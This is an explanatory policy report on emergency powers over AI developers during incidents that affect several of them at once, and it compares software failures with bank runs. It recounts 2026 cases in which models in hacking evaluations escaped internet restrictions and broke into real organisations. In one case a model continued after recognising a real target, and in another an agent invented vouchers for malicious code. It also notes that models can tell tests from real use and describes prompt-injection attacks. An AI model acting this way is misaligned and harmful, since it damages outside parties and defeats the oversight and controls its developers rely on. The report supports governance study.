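# Emergency powers over AI developers during incidents that affect several of them at once

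## What is a shared AI incident, and what would emergency powers do?

A shared AI incident is an event that harms or endangers the systems of several AI developers at the same time. This can happen when developers have built the same flaw into their models, when they rent computers from the same supplier, when many people or organizations have copies of one model, or when AI systems from different companies trigger harmful behavior in one another. Emergency powers would let a public authority order the developers to act immediately, before a full hearing or court review. Such an instruction is called an emergency order, and the authority named in advance by law to issue it is called the designated body. Governments have long held comparable powers over airlines and nuclear plants. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, writes that almost no such arrangements exist for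 AI.

### Models, weights and the companies that run them

AI models are programs that learn from data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the numbers that represent how strongly the parts of its network connect. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference. A company that halts inference on its own machines stops only its own service. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, though each law defines them differently, by computing power, spending or revenue.

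Many of these models now work as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, defines an agent as an AI that plans, carries out tasks over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, use websites or pass work to other agents. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a faulty agent may send a payment before anyone notices the error. Developers or operators have lost control of an AI system when it acts outside their instructions and they cannot readily stop it.

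Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can change or withdraw a model for every customer at once. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Either way, much of the computing happens in data centres owned by cloud providers, which rent out computers. Responsibility for an agent is therefore spread over its developer, the business that deploys it, the cloud platform and the open-source community. The Singapore document concludes that none of them can ensure alone that agents are safe.

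### Four routes to a shared incident

Rival companies train their models with similar methods and on overlapping data, so their models may share weaknesses. Engineers call failures that result from a shared weakness common-cause failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, lists weaknesses that could disrupt agents everywhere within a short time, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that get many different models past their safeguards), poisoned training data, and hidden instructions that one agent reads and passes on to the next. As of July 2026, researchers had shown such attacks only as proofs of concept, and none had caused a major loss.

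There is firmer evidence that separately built models behave alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model they isolated the part of its trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. These residuals moved together, more strongly among more capable models, and it made no significant difference whether one company had built both models in a pair. If each residual has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models is ρ, the average over N models has variance

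(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, so the second sets a floor. In the experiment this floor was 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings from question answering, where models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. None of this concerns security flaws directly, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether their pattern holds outside markets. Still, it is unwise to assume that a model is sound merely because a different company made it. A developer that finds a common flaw can repair only its own model, and a public warning may tell attackers where to look before the other developers have a fix.

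Developers that share a supplier can be hit by the same incident even if their models are different. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking on which AI agents run, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. An outage, a wrong setting or a successful attack at one of them could affect several developers at once. A developer cannot repair a data centre it rents or see whether an intruder there has also reached its competitors. Model developers also supply thousands of other businesses, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80% of that market. Most of those businesses keep a second company's model as a backup. This helps when one provider fails, but not if both models run in the affected cloud or have the same flaw.

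A developer cannot shut down copies of its model that run on machines it doesn't control. A thief who steals the weights can run such copies, and a company that publishes its weights lets anyone do so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that the publisher cannot recall the model or observe how people use it, and that a corrected version helps only where users choose to install it. Somebody can also remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself, which makes its account of these limits somewhat more credible. If a published model later proves too dangerous, the framework says, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. In practice that would mean download sites, cloud providers and the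 businesses that run copies. The largest models need substantial computing power, which limits where they can run and gives such a response some chance of working.

Agents that each work well alone can also cause trouble together. They may fail to coordinate, work against each other, collude against their users, or react to one another in a loop that nobody designed. Ross and colleagues built a simulated market to see how shared information matters. With neutral commentary, AI traders kept prices closer to true value than random traders did. Then the researchers told every agent the same falsehood in every round, that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When AI agents did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each run used one company's model, and each setting had three runs. The experiment therefore shows how a common falsehood spreads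 through similar agents, but it did not test a mix of rival companies' agents. In a real incident of this kind, each developer would see only its own agents' side of the exchange. If it withdrew those agents, the others would keep running and might be disturbed further.

### Developers A, B and C

Suppose three developers' models have the same flaw: certain text hidden in a web page makes an agent ignore its operator's instructions and follow an attacker's. Developer A is large, and its model has already caused $150 million of damage. Developer B is equally large but has had no incident. Developer C is a foreign company with low revenue that has published its model's weights, so people in many countries run copies that C cannot control.

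These figures matter because pending American bills set thresholds near them. A's damage is above the $100 million that could trigger an order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, as described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). It is far below the $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover C if C earns less than $500 million a year from AI, the threshold given by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

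If A shuts its model down and nobody else acts, the attackers can turn to B, and so can A's customers. Customers that keep B's model as a backup will switch to it within minutes, moving their work from one vulnerable model to another.

### How an emergency power differs from other tools

Ordinary regulation sets duties in advance and leaves time for objections and appeals. It could require all three developers to test for hidden instructions before they release a model. By the time the attack is spreading, such a rule has already had whatever effect it will have.

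A developer may also withdraw a model voluntarily. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, about a week after releasing it. Voluntary action is quick and needs no new law, and for A it may well be enough. B's position is harder, because it would give up income over an accident it has not had, with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint where nobody verifies and enforces it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in September 2026, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), but a general call does not commit either company to stop a particular model at a particular time.

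Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, separates containment, the measures that stop an incident from spreading, from the investigation that follows. In the rapid phase of the proposal, developers notify a government agency, which coordinates containment. Once the immediate danger is over, the agency looks for the root cause and can require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. That power would cover B, but only after the incident, and Ortega leaves open whether and how the scheme would apply to open-weight models such as C's.

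With an emergency power, the binding instruction would come during the incident instead of afterwards, and it would also apply to companies that have done no harm so far. Ortega cites an aviation precedent for its speed. On 11 September 2001, the US aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Even airlines that had lost no aircraft had to land their planes. An order to B would rest on the same reasoning and have a similar drawback, since B's customers would lose a service that had not yet failed them. Some of those customers may be using the model to defend their own networks against the attack.

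### From detection to release

An emergency order comes fairly late in the sequence of detection, notification, decision, order, containment and release. Delay at any step can leave too little time for the next.

Detection is slow partly because a faulty agent often does not crash. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that it may look healthy while producing plausible but wrong results. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments depend on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A shared incident is harder to recognize because A's engineers see the fault in A's model and learn that it is common only if somebody tries the same attack on the other models. That is easy with C's model, because its weights are public, but testing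 B's service for weaknesses may require B's permission.

A then has to notify the government. Its staff may not know whether the event counts as an incident, especially at night with no specialist on call. Ortega proposes making each developer write down, before release, why its model poses no national security risk. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would then be reportable. Ortega concedes that this rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. Without a working duty to report, the delay can be very long. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian agency that OpenAI's agents had breached a government portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Even if A reports promptly, its report doesn't warn B or C unless the government passes it on. California, New York and the EU now require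 incident reports, but as The Future Society notes, reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

Deciding to intervene requires a threshold and an agency responsible for the decision. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A threshold based on damage would settle A's case but not B's, where there is no damage until the attackers arrive. Officials may also lose hours working out which agency is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to settle this in advance for each scenario.

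Next, the designated body has to write an order that the right company can carry out. This takes legal authority over the company and enough technical knowledge to name the model versions and functions that must stop. An order that is too narrow leaves the flaw open in another product, while one that is too broad cuts off services that were safe. For C, the body may have no authority over the developer, and would then have to direct its order to cloud providers and download sites in its own country or ask a foreign government for help.

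Containment can be milder than a shutdown. A developer can block accounts, limit access to customers it has vetted, or disable one capability, such as web browsing. But the technical means may fail. Tom's Hardware reports that in a September 2026 incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not work and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may come too late if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot to estimate what a government would need to have in place. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated were indispensable, so one gap could defeat the whole response. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and they do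 not rely on the numbers. The result is still a reason to doubt that a shutdown power alone would be enough.

Release means lifting the order once somebody has judged that the repair works. A company that paused by choice can judge this itself, but under an emergency order the designated body has to make or approve the judgement while customers press for the service to return. Tests may mislead the body. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a repaired model might pass and still fail outside. A and B may also be ready at different times, and whichever returns first gains customers. For C there is little to release, because it can publish a corrected model but the old copies will keep running wherever users do not replace them.

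## Which incidents have involved several AI developers?

The four well-documented cases all became public between July and December 2026. Three began in security tests, in which a developer or an outside tester switches off some of a model's safeguards to find out how well the model can attack computers. The fourth concerns weaknesses in encryption that two companies found while testing their models. None closely resembles the example of developers A, B and C, but they provide real dates for steps the example could only describe. In one case, a single mistake affected four developers.

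### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and datasets, announced that an AI system acting on its own had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, removed the intruder and told law enforcement. It did not know whose model had carried out the attack. The model could have been a commercial service with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model running on somebody's own machines.

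Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. During an internal test of hacking skills, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI set out the order of events in a later technical report. Agents running on the two models reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. After learning of the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems followed on 19 July, but nothing at first connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced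 two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had therefore detected, contained and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages through an unintended channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the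 significance of the messages. A legal duty to report incidents might not have helped much, because the same people would have had to recognize one.

Stopping the models also took time. OpenAI began halting the tests on 19 July and had shut down the known work involving the research model's family by 23 July. It ended all training and inference for the research model on 25 July. It then found one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used the research model, and every copy was under the company's control.

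OpenAI and Hugging Face dealt with each other directly. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behavior. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. It was unclear whether the company would withdraw its report to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

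When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An emergency order that halted several commercial models during an attack could also prevent other defenders from using them, and not all of those defenders would have a substitute ready.

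This was only partly a shared AI incident. It damaged systems at two companies, since the agents also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, by Axios' count. But every agent belonged to one developer, which could stop them all. The incident could have spread more widely if the agents had altered Hugging Face's public models and software packages, because the changes could have reached any developer that downloaded the files. Hugging Face checked them and found no tampering.

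### One testing company and four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company stopped all its hacking tests that day and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. On 27 July it tried to notify all three organizations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

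All three cases came from tests built with Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking skills for several leading developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one exercise, Irregular had also invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website. In a September follow-up, Anthropic counted a fourth incident, also in a test by Irregular.

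Three other developers had used Irregular's tests and had similar cases. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had attacked a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. This case was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Meta disclosed its case a day later and blamed a wrong setting at Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned the company's containment and monitoring. Google's case was the last to become public. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that the company's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

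| Developer | How and when it learned | Public disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own review, 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | About seven weeks |

Google disclosed its incident only when The Wall Street Journal asked about it. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google held that the break-ins had done no harm and so did not call for disclosure. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding its security holes. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had informed the three victims and federal authorities. The comparison to a bug bounty is weak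 because the three companies had not invited anyone to test their security. The incident also suggests that a reporting rule could miss a great deal if developers may decide for themselves whether an event was harmful.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that its customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". It traces them to a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident.

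Woodward's argument is more convincing. Anthropic's first three cases came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the company name. All three involved an internet connection that should not have been there. The break-ins also happened on different dates and had different victims. "Common-cause failure" is the more accurate description, because a mistake at one supplier allowed rival companies' models to cause a series of separate break-ins. The break-ins harmed outsiders, and Irregular reports no evidence that any customer's own systems were breached.

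The models' own behavior also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, partly because the models had been given a false picture of where they were. That is fair for much of what happened, but one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

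Only Irregular was in a position to see all four developers' cases, and it left the disclosures to them. It wrote in its August post that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly. Google had not yet done so, so anyone counting cases from the public record that month would have found three developers instead of four. The Record pointed out that Irregular gave no total. A supplier has good commercial reasons to keep its customers' secrets, so a designated body would probably need the power to demand a full list.

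The events were also hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs are full of simulated attacks. Once the events were found, Irregular disabled the faulty test and later cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor. If an authority had needed to intervene, a single order to Irregular would have been more effective than separate orders to the four developers.

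### Two developers' models in one government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the last week of July. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

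This is also the closest recorded case to trouble between rival companies' agents. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. AISI's count implies that this agent was Mythos 5. The contact was one-way and had little effect, but nobody had planned it.

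AISI ended this incident faster than any developer ended theirs. Its security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They didn't need anyone's consent, because both companies' models were running in AISI's own test environment. AISI took longer to tell the developers, and OpenAI heard on 3 August, six days after the alert. The delay probably did no damage because the runs were over, but it would have mattered if the fault had also affected the version the public was using.

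### The encryption weaknesses

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government. They are keeping their methods and the dates of discovery secret, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were or which company was first. In July, Anthropic had published some of its models' earlier cryptographic discoveries in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), since those did not affect any system in use.

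On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, said that the discoveries contributed to a "significant threat" to encryption. In a second statement, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat yet. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting the government's advice to move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers. They use different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses that the two companies found.

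The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards against the models' use in new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

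The separate discoveries give that argument some support. If two companies found such weaknesses within a few months of each other, a third may well do the same, perhaps in a country where the NSA has no influence. The two discoveries also explain why the agency would approach both companies at once, since a pause at only one would have achieved little.

If the newspaper's account is right, a government asked two leading developers to stop the same work at the same time, and neither announced that it would stop. Unlike the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the request was not binding, so the companies could choose their own precautions. They chose secrecy and tighter access over a halt. This doesn't mean officials should have been able to order one. They had just said publicly that there was no immediate, widespread threat, which would have been a poor basis for emergency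 action, and a halt could have interrupted work that helps defenders. The matter remains open until organizations have replaced the vulnerable encryption.

The danger in this case comes from what the models helped to discover, and it extends to everyone who relies on the encryption, including AI developers. No AI system failed, so the case fits none of the four routes to a shared incident.

### Which of the four routes have real cases?

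The clearest real case of an incident affecting several developers involved a shared supplier, Irregular. Its mistake affected four developers, but it exposed other organizations to their models and left the developers' own systems intact. None of these incidents involved a cloud provider failing.

The small episode at AISI is the only incident in which agents from different developers interacted. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face cooperated extensively, sharing tools and dividing up work, but they all came from one company. No documented case yet shows agents from rival developers triggering misbehavior in one another in ordinary use.

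No real incident has involved an attacker exploiting a weakness shared by several developers' models. Models from four companies did break into real systems under similar test conditions, but a fault in the tests triggered the break-ins.

No real incident has involved copied models either. Hugging Face could not rule out for five days that an open-weight model had attacked it, but the attack turned out to come from OpenAI's models, which were running under OpenAI's control.

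## How do software incidents differ from financial panics?

In the 2026 cases, developers and testers decided for themselves when to stop their models. Banks in trouble have less freedom, because US authorities can lend them money, guarantee their deposits, take them over or halt trading, and the law names in advance who may decide. Finance is an obvious model for emergency powers over AI developers, but software flaws do damage differently from the panics that officials built many of these tools to handle. In a panic, people can ruin a sound institution by rushing to withdraw their money.

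### How a panic works

Consider a bank that owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and has lent out the rest. The loans will bring in 80 if the bank waits for its borrowers to repay, but only 50 if it has to sell them today. If it can wait, it has exactly enough to repay every depositor.

Withdrawals of up to 20 do no harm, because the cash covers them. After that, the bank has to sell loans, and it loses 1.6 of future repayments for every 1 it pays out. If depositors withdraw 50, it pays 20 in cash and raises the other 30 by selling loans that would have brought in 48. The remaining loans are worth 32 and the bank still owes 50, so the depositors who stayed can expect 64% of their money. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay out only 70, and the last people in the queue get nothing.

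A depositor who expects the others to keep their money in the bank can safely do the same, but one who expects them to withdraw should withdraw first, even if the bank's loans are good. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it.

Now suppose a central bank promises to lend the bank up to 80 against its loans. If every depositor withdraws, the bank pays them with its 20 in cash and the borrowed 80, waits for its borrowers to repay, and then repays the central bank. Interest aside, nobody loses anything. Depositors who believe the promise have no reason to run, so the central bank may never have to lend the full amount. A central bank that does this is called a lender of last resort.

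Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model, and Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, worked through it with numbers. A hundred people each deposit 1, and the bank invests the money in a project. The project pays 2 per unit after two periods, or 1 if the bank ends it after the first. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits. If a fraction f withdraw early, each person who waits can receive

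2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

This comes to 1.813 when f = 0.25, as promised, and waiting is the better choice. The amount falls as f rises, reaching 1.28 at f = 0.5625. A depositor who expects more than 56 of the 100 to withdraw therefore does better by joining them. If 79 try to withdraw, the bank cannot pay even them in full.

The bank is vulnerable to runs because it gives people who need their money early 1.28, when the project on its own would have given them 1. A bank that promised only 1 would never suffer a run, but its customers would do no better than if they had invested directly.

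A bank run requires many people to change their minds at once, so it usually takes something that nearly everyone sees. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw their money, because they expect other readers to believe it.

In the model, two policies can also prevent a run. If depositors were certain that the bank would stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, they would never run, because those who waited would be sure of their 1.813. But if the number of people in real need varies, a freeze will leave some of them without money. Deposit insurance, the second policy, avoids this, and a government can back it with taxes. Diamond adds that a legal guarantee has an advantage over lending at officials' discretion, because depositors don't have to guess whether help will come.

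### Who may use the financial tools

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, routinely lends to sound banks against collateral, and in a crisis it can open a special lending program. According to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit*, the program must be open to a broad class of borrowers, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it. At least five members of the Federal Reserve's Board must vote for a loan unless US government or agency securities back it. If fewer than five are available, a unanimous vote of those available is enough, as long as there are at least two.

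The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC normally has to choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least, even if depositors lose money above that limit. *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, describes an exception for when those losses would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. The FDIC then recovers the cost through a special charge on the banking industry.

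Taking over an insured bank is routine by comparison. A supervisor closes it and the FDIC takes control. Since 2010 the government has also been able to take over other large financial companies, such as banks' parent companies. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* describes a "three keys" process. In most cases, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board and two thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the takeover, and the Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the President. If the company objects, a court has 24 hours to review the decision.

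The court may review only two of the seven findings the Secretary must make, that the company is in default or close to it and that it counts as a financial company. It may not consider whether a takeover would protect the financial system. Merrill (2013) told a congressional committee that this amounts to a rubber stamp. *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (U.S. Treasury, 2018) recommended keeping the power but letting the court review all seven findings. The dispute is still theoretical, because the government had never used the power when the Congressional Research Service described it.

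When share prices reach preset limits, trading halts without anyone having to vote that day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, lists the limits. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index within a day stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds.

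### Speed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, which kept far more in their accounts than the FDIC insured. On Wednesday, 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and by Friday morning the bank expected requests for another $100 billion. Together these sums equal four fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. Barr (2023), in *Bank Oversight*, testified for the Federal Reserve that the run took less than 24 hours.

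California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank at 11:15 on Friday morning. On Saturday, officials in Washington began preparing a guarantee for all depositors there and at Signature Bank, which was also failing. The Federal Reserve's Board met at 1:30 p.m. on Sunday to approve recommending the guarantee, and the FDIC's board approved its own recommendation shortly after 5 p.m. The Treasury Secretary signed at 5:56, and the public learned of the guarantee at 6:15, a little over two days after the first bank closed.

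Software can do comparable damage in much less time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, started using new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. On that server, an old function began sending unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, later found that Knight had made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

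On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by then. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

| Event | Time | Scale and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank run, 2023 | Under 24 hours | Withdrawals of over $40 billion; estimated cost to the insurance fund $20 billion |
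| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes until withdrawal | About 8.5 million computers; estimated losses $5.4 billion |
| Knight Capital error, 2012 | About 45 minutes | 4 million trades; loss of over $460 million |
| Flash crash, 2010 | About half an hour | Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest; most of the fall soon reversed |

The last event in the table shows that speed does not always distinguish software incidents from financial panics. On 6 May 2010, automated selling in the futures market set off a fall in US share prices that looked like a panic but happened as fast as a software incident. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* traces the current price limits on individual stocks to that day.

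The time officials have to make a decision matters more than how fast the damage spreads. At Silicon Valley Bank, they had a weekend when the banks were closed. The FDIC considers late Friday afternoon the ideal time to take over a large company because most of the world's markets are then closed until Monday. AI services don't close, so an attack on developer A's agents that began on a Friday evening would continue while officials discussed how to respond.

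Some software incidents also end before any authority could act. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in less time than the two boards and the Treasury Secretary needed to approve the guarantee on that Sunday, so an order would have added nothing. An emergency power is more useful when an incident lasts for hours or days and some of the companies are unaware of it or unwilling to stop. Several of the 2026 cases, including OpenAI's, lasted that long.

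### Spread

Fear can spread from one bank to another that has done nothing wrong. The Federal Reserve noted that the run on Silicon Valley Bank had put pressure on banks with similar customers, despite material differences between the banks. Signature Bank began losing deposits the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, and Signature failed two days later.

Debts and payments spread a bank's problems further. Several payroll companies used Silicon Valley Bank to process wages, so staff at businesses that had no account there were also paid late. Some depositors needed cash so urgently that they sold their claims on the bank for 90 cents on the dollar, two days before the government guaranteed those claims in full.

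A software fault affects only the systems that contain it, no matter how worried other people are. CrowdStrike's update, for example, did not affect Mac or Linux computers. Incidents can reach vulnerable systems in two different ways. CrowdStrike sent the same file directly to its customers, so most of the damage came almost at once. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, copied itself from one machine to the next. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports that WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017.

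Copying makes delay expensive. If 10 systems are affected at first and the number doubles every hour, the total after t hours is

10 × 2^t.

If an incident starts with 10 affected systems and the number doubles every hour, it reaches 640 after 6 hours and 40,960 after 12. The formula gives more than 10 million after 20 hours, but real outbreaks slow down before then because they run out of vulnerable machines. Partial measures can also limit the spread. If blocking some connections makes the number double every two hours instead of every hour, only 640 systems are affected after 12 hours.

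The flaw that developers A, B and C share could follow either pattern. An attacker who plants hidden text on popular websites would reach many agents at once, much as the CrowdStrike update reached many computers. If the text also included an instruction to post it elsewhere, the agents would spread the attack themselves. Something similar happened on a small and harmless scale in AISI's incident, when one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

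Financial panics and software incidents call for different first steps from an authority. In a panic, it can offer help to a whole class of banks without finding out which ones are weak, and a broad offer works better because it reassures more people. In a software incident, it has to know which systems have the flaw. Chatham House calls the fix for WannaCry relatively uncomplicated, but someone still had to identify the machines that needed it.

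### Remedy

The government's announcement of 12 March 2023 was effective in large part because it was public. Diamond explains that to stop a run, an authority has to convince depositors and also make sure they know that the others are convinced. Alongside the guarantee, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year against safe securities, which it counted at face value even if they would have sold for less. This is the rescue from the small example, in which the central bank lends 80 against loans that would sell for 50.

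GAO's figures suggest that the pressure then eased. Borrowing from the new program peaked at $79 billion in early April and fell slightly over the next two weeks. The Federal Reserve's ordinary lending fell from $153 billion in mid-March to $70 billion by 19 April. The figures cannot show what would have happened without the rescue, but they fit the model's prediction that a believable lender calms depositors.

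An announcement cannot repair a program, so engineers have to find the fault, write a correction, test it and install it on every affected machine. Stopping the cause may leave most of that work undone. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, it protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand, and the company needed about ten days to bring nearly all of them back. WannaCry stopped spreading on its first evening, after a security researcher bought a web address that the program checked before it ran, but the computers it had already locked stayed locked. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

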